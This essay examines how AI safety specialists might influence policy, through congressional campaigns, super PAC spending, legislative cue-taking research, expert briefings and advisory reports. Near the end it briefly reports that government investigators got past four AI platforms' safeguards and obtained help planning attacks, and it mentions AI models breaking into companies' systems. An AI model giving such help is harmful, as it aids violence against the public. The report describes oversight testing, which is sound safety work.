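People with STEM backgrounds ran for Congress in record numbers in 2018. Motta (2020), in *Political Scientists*, collected data on almost 200 of them. Three-quarters had never run for Congress before, and most of these newcomers were Democrats and men. Candidates were more likely to reach the general election if they were endorsed by 314 Action, which recruits scientists to run and helps fund their campaigns. The group probably chose candidates who already looked strong, so this does not show that the endorsement helped.

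The success rate depends heavily on whether it includes candidates who lost in the primaries. *Most science candidates lost, but is that a win for Trump?* (Marshall, 2018) reported that 314 Action endorsed 22 candidates for Congress that year and that eight of them (36 per cent) won. Scientific American's *Scientist–Politicians Rack Up Wins on Election Day* left out those who had lost in the primaries and reported eight wins and five losses, a success rate of 62 per cent.

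Most of the winners were not researchers. They included a paediatrician, a nurse, and a former Navy officer who had operated nuclear reactors. Only two first-time candidates with science doctorates got through their primaries, and Marshall reports that both lost in November. An AI researcher thinking of running has a background closer to those two candidates' than to most of the winners'.

The 2018 elections were also good for Democrats generally, and 314 Action endorses only Democrats. In 2020, when the party lost House seats, two of the group's eight House challengers had won and one race was still uncalled when Scientific American published *New Scientist-Candidates for U.S. Congress Fared Worse Than Expected in 2020* (2020). One of the two winners, Nikema Williams of Georgia, had majored in biology, but she had also been a state senator and a Planned Parenthood executive, and she was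 running for a safe seat. Sitting members won at least 12 of 14 races. 314 Action now advertises that it won 94 per cent of its federal incumbents' races in 2024, a figure that mostly reflects how rarely incumbents lose.

Money was a common obstacle for the newcomers. Eric Ding, a Harvard epidemiologist who came third in a Pennsylvania primary, told Marshall that most scientists don't have a large network outside universities to raise funds from. Andrew Rosenberg of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that a lawyer can go back to the law after a few years in politics, but a scientist may not be able to return to research. AI specialists can now raise money more easily than Ding could, but their knowledge goes out of date even faster than other scientists' does.

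### Carrick Flynn

Carrick Flynn is the clearest example of an AI specialist who went straight into a congressional race. After working on AI governance at Oxford and Georgetown, he ran in the 2022 Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon, campaigning mostly on preventing pandemics. A super PAC, which can spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate with candidates, spent more than $10 million to help him. Its main donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud.

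Flynn came second with about 18 per cent of the vote, half the share won by Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. The super PAC had spent more than $750 for each of his roughly 13,000 votes. During the campaign, rival candidates jointly condemned the spending, and Latino Democrats were angry when a second super PAC, close to the party's House leaders, spent about $1 million on Flynn instead of staying out of the race or supporting Salinas.

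Flynn might have done much worse without the money, since hardly anyone in the district knew him. But Salinas had worked with local unions and campaign groups for years, and a few months of advertising could not give him relationships like hers.

### Alex Bores

Alex Bores had a stronger starting position. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked at the data company Palantir before winning a seat in the New York State Assembly in 2022. He was the Assembly's lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, in return for changes that brought it closer to a California law and greatly reduced the fines.

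Bores then ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants one light federal framework for AI instead of state rules, made him its first target. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups that favour stricter rules defended him, above all Public First, founded by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's main fund had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

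Published totals for the race differ because they cover different groups. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* counts more than $8 million spent against Bores and more than $19 million for him. Of the money supporting him, over $13 million came from a Public First super PAC, $3.3 million from a fund financed by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from a group of AI workers and others. NDTV Profit also reports $8 million against him, but it puts Public First's spending at $15 million and omits the other two groups.

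On 23 June 2026 Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, by about 39 per cent to 35. The industry's money was probably not the main reason. Lasher had been Hochul's policy director, and both she and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million into supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

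The attacks may have helped Bores. His chance of winning on the betting market Kalshi rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31 per cent on the day before the vote. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that the backlash to the attacks had brought Bores close to a seat in Congress. But Encode supports AI safety laws, which gives Calvin a reason to say so, and the rise in the odds could also have come from the $19 million or from Bores's own campaigning.

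The defeat may have changed few votes in Congress. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either AI camp. Compared with electing Lasher, the main benefit AI safety groups were spending to get was a member who would put AI first and could explain it to colleagues. That would have made a difference only if other members were willing to listen to that member.

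### Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel

Scott Wiener was a deputy city attorney in San Francisco before voters elected him to the city's Board of Supervisors in 2010 and to the California Senate in 2016. In 2024 he wrote SB 1047, which would have made developers of very expensive AI models prepare safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue developers over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

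Wiener later introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, after Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who warn of dangers. It has no shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

In November 2026 Wiener won Nancy Pelosi's old House seat, although she had endorsed his opponent. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* credits him with more than 100 state laws and mentions AI only briefly, among issues such as housing, transgender rights and drug prices. Public First gave $3 million to a committee that supported him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, but he had already been winning elections in San Francisco for 16 years.

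Manny Rutinel, who won a House seat in Colorado on the same day, was one of the main sponsors of his state's 2024 AI law. As passed, the law required companies to guard against discrimination when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It has little to do with catastrophic risk, and the legislature postponed it in 2025, before it took effect.

Rutinel made his work on AI law central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But in the primary he also argued that a district where about 40 per cent of residents are Latino should have a Latino representative, according to The Colorado Sun's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026). Groups that work to elect Latinos spent $3 million to help him, about three times as much as Larsen's fund. He then beat the sitting Republican by 15 points, in a district where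 both previous elections had been decided by less than one point. Super PACs spent more than $32 million in the district, according to KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026). AI money cannot plausibly explain a swing that large in a year when Democrats won almost everywhere.

### Did politicians do better than specialists?

| Candidate | Earlier work | Time in elected office before running | AI law | Result |
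|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn | AI governance research | None | None | Lost the 2022 primary |
| Bores | Software and data | About three years | RAISE Act | Lost the 2026 primary |
| Wiener | Law | About 15 years | SB 53 | Won in 2026 |
| Rutinel | Law and economics | Just over a year | Colorado's AI law | Won in 2026 |

Wiener was an established state politician who took up AI and won, while Flynn was an AI specialist who took up politics and lost. The other two cases do not fit that pattern. Rutinel won but was hardly established, since he had entered the Colorado House in late 2023 by winning an appointment to a vacant seat, according to Colorado Politics' *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Colorado’s 8th CD Democratic primary* (2026). Bores lost despite having more legislative experience than Rutinel and a longer record on frontier AI.

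The winners seem to have had strong support for reasons unrelated to AI. Wiener had a long record in San Francisco, and Rutinel had Latino organisations and a national swing to his party. Bores was popular too, but Lasher had more support from the local party. Flynn had money but almost no other support. These are only four races, though, and Flynn is the only one of these candidates who had never held office, so the claim that pure specialists lose rests mainly on him and the scientists who ran in 2018.

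AI safety specialists still helped the politicians pass laws. Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, were among the official sponsors of SB 1047. A specialist who helps someone like Wiener write a bill can avoid the cost and uncertainty of a campaign.

Voters may also be starting to care more about AI. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a survey in which AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues, though its importance had grown faster than any other's. In NBC's November exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Much of this concern is about data centres and jobs, so it may not help a candidate who talks mainly about testing frontier models.

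Republicans can win with this message too. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to, and criticised AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate. He won in June.

### What the super PACs' records mean

Public First, on the safety side, backed 17 candidates for Congress in 2026 and ten (59 per cent) won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future, on the industry's side, backed 48, of whom 41 (85 per cent) had won when two of its races were still uncalled. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The difference in win rates does not show that the industry's money worked better.

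Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 35 per cent chance. Even if its advertisements persuade nobody, it should expect about 41 wins, 38 from the safe group and nearly three from the rest. Measuring the effect of its money would require knowing each candidate's chances before the money arrived.

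Most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which summarises a report in WIRED. They included Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, on whom two committees that support the AI industry had spent $4.8 million. These losses don't prove that the spending was useless, because Republicans lost across the country, including several whom Public First had supported.

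Most of the money had gone into the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. November's results are therefore very weak evidence of what the money did. The networks' candidates did even better in the primaries. According to CNBC, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates and ten of Public First's 11 had won by the middle of the year, but those lists also included many incumbents.

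Money may matter more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and can't just choose their party. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that campaign contact persuaded almost nobody in general elections but sometimes had an effect in primaries. Flynn's and Bores's campaigns suggest that even in primaries, a very large sum may not be enough.

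The advertisements also make it hard to interpret a win as a vote on AI policy. Gold reported that Leading the Future's first advertisement for a Texas candidate called him a Trump conservative and did not mention AI directly. The group's attacks on Bores focused on his time at Palantir and his donors.

Super PACs may be trying to influence other politicians more than voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the networks were partly sending legislators a signal. One side was signaling that it would attack those who regulate AI without the industry's input, and the other that it would support those who lead on regulation. The model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown won a Senate seat again in 2026.

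It is unclear whether anyone heeded the signal. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. The network also lost support over its attack on Bores. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff, and the network's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. But some legislators may have quietly decided not to sponsor AI bills because of the threat, and those decisions would leave no record.

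### Whom members listen to

A new House member has one of 435 votes, so most of their influence has to come from persuading others. Political scientists use the term "cue-taking" for when a legislator follows the vote of a trusted, better-informed colleague. Cue-taking is hard to measure because colleagues who trust each other usually agree anyway. Fong's *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress* addressed this problem by studying what happened when a member suddenly joined a new committee.

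Members usually join committees just after an election, when much else is changing, so Fong used only the 289 cases between 1979 and 2015 in which someone joined mid-session to replace a member who had died, resigned or moved. Each new member then learned about the committee's subject from hearings and meetings. Fong checked whether the new member's close colleagues began to vote with them more often on that committee's bills.

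He treated a colleague as close if they had co-sponsored at least ten of the member's bills over the previous three Congresses, or five if they belonged to the other party. He then matched each pair of legislators with a similar pair in which neither had joined the committee. In simplified form, his model is:

change in agreement = a × joined + b × close + c × (joined × close) + controls + error

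"Joined" is 1 if one member of the pair joined the committee and 0 otherwise, and "close" is 1 if the other member often co-sponsored the first member's bills. The cue-taking effect is c, the extra agreement that appears only when both equal 1.

Fong estimated that when a member of Congress gained expertise, close colleagues voted with that member 2.9 percentage points more often. They had agreed on 73.5 per cent of votes before, so the new expertise removed about a ninth of their disagreement, or roughly four votes over a two-year Congress. The effect was about 4.5 points between members of different parties. It was only 1.4 points within a party, too small to distinguish from chance, probably because members of the same party tend to vote together whether or not one of them is an expert.

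Pressure from the new committee member does not seem to explain the result. A member can press hardest on colleagues who rely on that member's co-sponsorship, but the effect was no larger for them. If the effect came from members' power over the committee's agenda, it should also have disappeared when they left the committee, but it did not.

The average legislator had nearly 46 such sources of advice, counting a colleague on two committees twice. Fong multiplied this by about four votes per source and concluded that cue-taking decided around 18 per cent of all votes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 32 per cent. This figure is less reliable than the 2.9-point estimate because the multiplication can count the same changed vote twice if two trusted colleagues both recommend a yes.

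These results are encouraging for a member who understands AI, especially one with friends in the other party. But the study left out first-term members, because the method required votes from an earlier Congress, and a newcomer has few colleagues who have co-sponsored their bills. In Fong's data, a fifth of members received two-thirds of the close connections, while 35 per cent had none. The expertise he studied came from sitting on a committee, so the study doesn't show whether colleagues would defer to someone because of a doctorate in machine learning.

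A specialist who wins a seat should try to join a committee that handles AI and spend the first term writing bills that colleagues want to cosponsor. Even if the specialist changes four of each colleague's votes, this will rarely change an outcome, because most votes in Congress are not close.

### Which careers prepare people to pass laws

At least some state legislatures seem to be good preparation for Congress. Bucchianeri, Volden and Wiseman (2020), in *Do Effective State Legislators Become Effective Lawmakers in Congress?*, scored state legislators in 46 states much as Crosson and colleagues scored House members. They compared each legislator's score with the usual score for someone with the same party status, seniority and committee position, then followed those who went on to the US House.

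Serving in a state legislature made no clear difference by itself to how effective members were in Congress. The members who did better had been unusually effective in "professional" legislatures, which meet for much of the year, pay well and employ many staff. Members who had performed 50 per cent above expectations in such a legislature scored about 0.12 points higher in Congress than those who had performed 50 per cent below, on a scale where the average member scores 1. That is about as much as a member normally gains from nearly three more terms.

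The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the main estimate is barely larger than its standard error. The benefit is also small compared with the benefit of holding power in the House. In the same data, belonging to the majority party was worth about 0.4 points and chairing a committee about 2.3. Wiener comes from California's full-time legislature, where he passed many laws, and Rutinel from one that normally meets for only four months a year. Both will probably gain more from entering Congress with a Democratic majority than from their experience as state legislators.

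Other jobs seem to help less than candidates claim. *Prior Experience and State Legislative Effectiveness* (Hansen and Treul, 2024) covers almost 52,000 terms served by state legislators. Lawyers had an average predicted effectiveness score of 1.28, compared with 0.86 for former government employees and 0.99 for people from politics and advocacy, who did almost the same as everyone else. Former mayors, councillors and school board members did no better than people who had never held office, but new state senators did somewhat better if they had served in the state's lower house.

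This is limited evidence against AI specialists spending years in government before running for office, because the data recorded only the job a person held on entering the legislature. Someone who had recently opened a shop after 20 years in the civil service would count as a business owner. Lawyers may also do well partly because their colleagues more often make them committee chairs, although the gap remained when the researchers accounted for this. Hansen and Treul did not score scientists or engineers separately.

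### Two members with technical training

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, spent more than 20 years as a physicist at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. He first won a House seat in 2008, lost it in 2010 and returned two years later. Before the 2018 elections, he was the only member of Congress with a doctorate in science, according to Daley's *US Scientists Running for Office in Record Numbers*. Few scientists could match the money he had for a campaign, because he had co-founded a successful stage lighting company when he was young.

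One of Foster's best-known efforts was to allow federal funding for a national patient number, which could help hospitals that sometimes confused patients with similar names. Congress had barred the health department from spending money on one since the late 1990s, partly to protect privacy. In 2019 the House voted 246 to 178, with support from both parties, for Foster's amendment to lift the ban, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final law.

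Foster's training has been more directly useful on AI chips, because he had designed integrated circuits as a physicist. In 2025 he helped introduce a bill that would make advanced chips report their location, so that officials could detect smuggling to China. He could tell colleagues from experience that this was technically possible. But Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican without that background, had introduced a similar bill days earlier, so Congress would probably have considered the idea without Foster.

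Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the FRONTIER Act, is closer to being an AI specialist. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and ran a video game company. He served on a city council and for six years in the state assembly before entering the House in 2021. In 2024 House leaders chose him to chair a bipartisan task force on AI, and his technical background was an obvious reason. He has probably had more influence over the text of a federal AI law than any other technically trained member.

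Obernolte's career shows that someone with an AI degree can rise quickly once in Congress. It also shows that the degree doesn't determine which policies a politician supports, since many AI safety groups opposed the limits on state laws in his July bill. Voters who want stricter rules would learn more from a candidate's positions than from their degree.

### State legislatures and Westminster

Bores, Wiener and Rutinel have each achieved more on AI in state legislatures than any member of Congress has on frontier AI. Wiener was one of 40 state senators, and his party controlled both chambers and the governor's office. In Washington he will be one of 435 representatives, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate before they reach a president who can veto them. A specialist who wants to write an AI law in the next few years might do better to run for a state seat, which also costs much less.

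Congress may override state AI laws, and from January Wiener and Rutinel can help prevent that. Keeping a clause out of a bill is easier than passing a new law, so they may well have more success defending SB 53 and Colorado's law than extending them nationwide.

In Britain a new MP can reach executive office much sooner. Kanishka Narayan first won a seat in July 2024 and became AI minister in September 2025. Money is also less of an obstacle, because the law limited a typical candidate's spending to about £20,000 in the last weeks of the 2024 campaign. But a party must first select the candidate for a winnable seat, which can take years of local work. A minister must also publicly support the government's AI policy or resign.

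## When do governments listen to outside AI experts?

Outside experts have more freedom than ministers because they can criticise a government's AI policy without having to resign, but nobody in government has to listen to them. Finding out when officials do listen is difficult because politicians tend to consult people they already agree with. A few researchers have got round this by choosing at random which politicians would hear the evidence.

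### What a 15-minute briefing can do

As a doctoral student, Adam Zelizer persuaded the speaker's office in a southern US state legislature to let him study its members. He joined the veterans caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs, as an unpaid intern. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) describes writing one-page reports on 16 bills and picking four at random to discuss with each of 76 legislators. The reports explained what problem a bill addressed, how it would change the law and what it would cost. One bill would have helped students training as military officers, whose extra courses used up their state scholarships before they finished their degrees.

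Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1 per cent of the others, so he gained roughly one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators he briefed on a bill. Each meeting took about 15 minutes and covered four bills, so 20 meetings should have produced about four extra signatures. That is a good use of an intern's time, although cosponsoring a bill commits a legislator to very little.

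The briefings seem to have conveyed negative information too. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and legislators who had heard about the bill from Zelizer were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it, even though its sponsor had corrected the error by then. This evidence comes from only one bill, which Zelizer singled out after the fact.

His briefings mainly influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills and had little effect on the rest. The pattern was clear on only one of his two measures of agreement, so it may not hold up. If it does, an AI specialist who briefs hostile legislators will mostly waste time, and briefing everyone could drive the two sides further apart.

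In 2016 Zelizer repeated the experiment to see whether information spreads between legislators who share an office suite. Combining both years, he found that legislators he had not briefed on a bill were more likely to cosponsor it if he had briefed their office-mate. *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (Zelizer 2019) put this spillover at 80 per cent of the direct effect, but Zelizer later estimated it at about 60 per cent in an interview, *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (Grossmann 2022). Even the lower figure is uncertain, because *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) gives a spillover of zero for the first year alone, so the whole effect comes from the second. Still, the combined result fits Fong's finding that members of Congress follow well-informed colleagues.

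It may also matter who gives the briefing. In the second year, a disabled veteran who ran his own interest group briefed some of the legislators, using the same background material. His meetings raised cosponsorship by an estimated 0.7 points, compared with 4.4 for Zelizer's that year, but both estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference. Zelizer suspects that legislators discount what they hear from someone who badly wants a bill to pass. He did not watch the veteran's meetings, though, so they may have differed from his in other ways. Many AI safety specialists work for groups with a cause, and legislators may discount their advice too.

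These bills were uncontroversial, and only one of the 16 in the first year got any votes against it on the floor. Zelizer expects much smaller effects on issues that legislators have already thought about and that party leaders and voters are pressing them on. He also told Grossmann that in experiments by the political scientist Daniel Bergan, contact from voters moved legislators about three times as much as Zelizer's briefings did.

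A briefing would probably now change few minds about whether to regulate frontier AI at all. But an AI bill also contains many clauses that voters are unlikely to call their legislators about, such as the definition of a reportable incident. Fong, who has worked in the Senate, made a similar point to Grossmann: votes can greatly affect people's lives without attracting their attention. A short, fair explanation of such a clause might work about as well as Zelizer's reports did.

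Legislators need explanations because they are not especially good at judging policy themselves. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025), by Zelizer, Patricia Kirkland and Elizabeth Dorssom, compared how much legislators and a large sample of the public knew about what proposals would cost the government, and how much each group learned from expert research. The legislators started with inaccurate and biased beliefs and reasoned no better than the public. But by the time they voted, they seemed to rely on accurate beliefs, which the researchers attribute to the legislature's procedures.

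That result is reassuring about budgets, where official analysts can give every legislator an estimate of what a bill will cost. Nobody can give a comparable estimate of how much a bill would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, and Congress no longer has OTA to attempt one. Legislators may therefore still have mistaken beliefs when they vote on frontier AI.

### Why good evidence often goes unused

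Executives can act on evidence without assembling a majority. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) studied Brazilian mayors, who have considerable power over local policy. At a national convention, the researchers invited a random half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute talk on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Fifteen to 24 months later, 32 per cent of the towns whose mayors were not invited were sending such letters. A mayor's attendance at the talk raised the town's chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors came, so 100 invitations changed the policy of about four towns.

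In a separate experiment, Brazilian officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the results of research on early childhood programmes. Most then moved their beliefs towards the results, and they gave more weight to larger studies. About a quarter did not change their beliefs.

The mayors' response is encouraging for an expert who can meet a minister or an agency head. But reminder letters are cheap and simple, and no industry lobbies against them. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that telling the mayors to send the letters, without showing them any evidence, might have worked just as well. The experiment provides little evidence about whether research could persuade a president to restrict a large company.

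American cities often ignored evidence that they had helped to produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials in which city departments had tested small changes to letters and emails, usually to get people to do things like pay a bill on time. The cities later used the tested idea in only 27 per cent of cases. They were only slightly more likely to adopt ideas that had clearly worked (30 per cent) than those that had done nothing or made things worse (25 per cent).

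The strongest predictor of whether a city adopted the new wording was whether it had already been sending a similar letter. Cities that had done so adopted it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the trial had needed a new letter. Researchers and practitioners who predicted the results expected a far smaller gap. DellaVigna and colleagues put the gap down to inertia, because someone was already responsible for an existing letter and only had to change the text. When they asked city employees what would help most, the employees ranked prioritisation by their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

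An AI rule is much more expensive and more contested than a letter about parking fines, so the percentages do not apply to it. The same inertia probably affects AI policy, since a new AI duty also needs staff, a budget and somebody in charge. California's SB 53, for example, requires companies to report serious AI incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which already existed. Experts who can attach a proposal to an existing office, form or budget line may have more success than those who improve the evidence for a new agency.

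### California's working group

The clearest case of outside experts shaping an AI law began in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill. Several of the best-known experts had backed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Canadian-British pioneer of neural networks, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the co-author of a standard AI textbook. Newsom asked another group of experts to help him work out what to do instead.

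Newsom chose three people to lead the group: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who ran the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and finished their report that June. They recommended that developers disclose more about how they test their models, and that the state collect reports of incidents and protect whistleblowers. They supported outside evaluation of models, and warned against using computing power alone to decide which developers a law should cover. The group took no position on any particular bill.

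Until July, Senator Scott Wiener's new bill, SB 53, mostly covered whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. That month, weeks after the report came out, he added requirements that developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The final law also put its heaviest duties on developers that cross a computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, which is roughly what the group had advised. The group had also recommended outside audits, which the July text would have required from 2030, but legislators removed them before the bill passed.

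Judging by the dates, the report probably changed both the bill's text and Newsom's decision to sign it. Most of its ideas were old, since SB 1047 had also contained safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The group added the approval of people Newsom had picked himself, which made it easier for him to accept parts of a policy he had rejected the year before. He might have signed a lighter bill anyway. But he had announced the group publicly and had its recommendations when the next bill arrived, and few experts are in such a good position.

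### Reports with no decision attached

The International AI Safety Report has had far more authors but less visible effect. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 agreed to support a shared account of the science, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The report covered what general-purpose AI could do, what harm it might cause and how well the known safeguards worked. By design, it did not recommend policies.

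Less than two weeks later, governments met in Paris for the next AI summit, where the report might have influenced a decision. US vice-president JD Vance told them he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Bengio's team published a second edition of the report in February 2026 without US backing.

No government seems to have changed a law because of the report, but it has had some indirect influence. California's working group used it to describe the risks of frontier models, so part of Bengio's account reached Governor Newsom through experts he had chosen. Officials in countries that cannot afford their own testing institute may also rely on it, though that would be hard to detect. Avoiding recommendations helped Bengio get 30 countries to take part, but it also meant that the report offered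 no specific policy to adopt, even to ministers who agreed with all of it.

In October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed at its first meeting to commission a study of AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a successor to the committee that Nixon abolished. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The task force must also write its own report within 120 days, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

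PCAST had published nothing on these risks by early December, so its study has not yet changed any decision. The arrangements do not suggest that the study will lead to strict rules. Officials described a task force that would leave most risk management to companies, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The task force did not discuss new laws at its first meeting. One of its members, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had called AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist.

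A government can also commission a report to show that it is doing something. When the Associated Press asked the White House about the troubled federal testing centre, it mentioned the PCAST study instead of answering the specific questions, according to ABC News. Even so, a report that the president asked for is harder for his officials to dismiss than an unsolicited one. If it identifies a serious gap, supporters of regulation in the next Congress will quote it.

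### Warnings, testimony and letters

In March 2023 Bengio, Russell and thousands of others signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

A second statement that May got a better response. Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, joined Bengio, Russell and the heads of the leading AI companies in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said publicly that his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and about a week later he announced the Bletchley Park summit. The statement probably made the summit easier to justify, but Sunak was already interested in the subject. His government was setting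 up its AI taskforce, and he had met the heads of three AI companies a few days before the statement came out.

Testimony in Washington has had similar results. Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appeared before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In September its leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a plan to license developers of advanced AI, but Congress never enacted it. Licensing was already popular in the subcommittee before the three testified, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed it there in May. The three witnesses may have given the senators more confidence or better details, but there is no sign that they changed any senator's mind.

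Hinton has kept up his warnings, saying in late 2026 that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes two members of Congress who took up such warnings. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development, and Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton by name. Sanders had been asking for tighter limits on AI since at least the year before. As Zelizer's results would predict, the information mostly reached people who were inclined to agree. It can still be useful, because a sympathetic senator who can quote a Nobel laureate may work harder on a bill.

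On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It is hard to connect any government decision to their letter. At the end of September, Trump agreed a voluntary accord with technology executives that relies on outside auditors and on companies policing themselves, which falls far short of pacing development. The accord also followed a summer in which AI models had broken into real companies' systems, which would have given officials reason to call in the executives even without the letter.

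Unlike the California report, open letters rarely contain text that an official could adopt. Professors also risk little by signing them, so a reader learns little from one more professor's name. Employees of AI companies risk more, since a slowdown could cost them money and their managers might resent their signing. That may make their letter more persuasive, but a government still needs someone to turn it into a proposal.

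### How officials find their experts

Few officials read academic journals, so a specialist's paper usually reaches government through a summary, a colleague or a think tank. Think tanks employ people to write for officials and to have arguments ready when officials want them. They also let specialists concentrate on a single subject, which most legislative aides don't have time to do.

The best example on AI is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Its researchers, including Saif Khan, mapped the supply chain for advanced chips and argued in 2021 that the United States and its allies should restrict China's access to the machines that make them. Khan, his colleague Ben Buchanan and the centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, all took jobs in the Biden administration, which imposed such restrictions in October 2022. The centre's influence is difficult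 to separate from that of its former staff, who could by then act on their own research. The idea also had earlier support from the first Trump administration, which had pressed the Netherlands not to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines.

In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute proposed a national laboratory for testing advanced AI in June 2023, and Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute that autumn. But the taskforce that became the institute was already hiring by June, so the proposal may only have encouraged ministers to continue.

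Anyone can respond to a consultation, but a single response is easily overlooked. More than 10,000 people and organisations sent the White House comments for its 2025 AI Action Plan. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined almost 1,700 comments on proposed US rules and found that agencies tended to change the rules in the direction businesses wanted. Other groups' comments had no such effect. Businesses may do better because they send details about costs that officials need and cannot easily get elsewhere. AI specialists can also provide details that officials lack, such as how a developer could technically comply with a definition while avoiding its purpose.

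Experts need an invitation to testify, which usually comes on the advice of committee staff. A good opportunity is coming early in 2027. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is about to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has said that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks. She had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to test the safeguards on four widely used AI platforms. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got past all of them in less than 12 hours of testing each and used the answers to help plan attacks that GAO judged largely viable. Specialists who help Hassan's staff understand the GAO report in December may have more effect than the witnesses, because the staff will be deciding whom to invite and what to ask.

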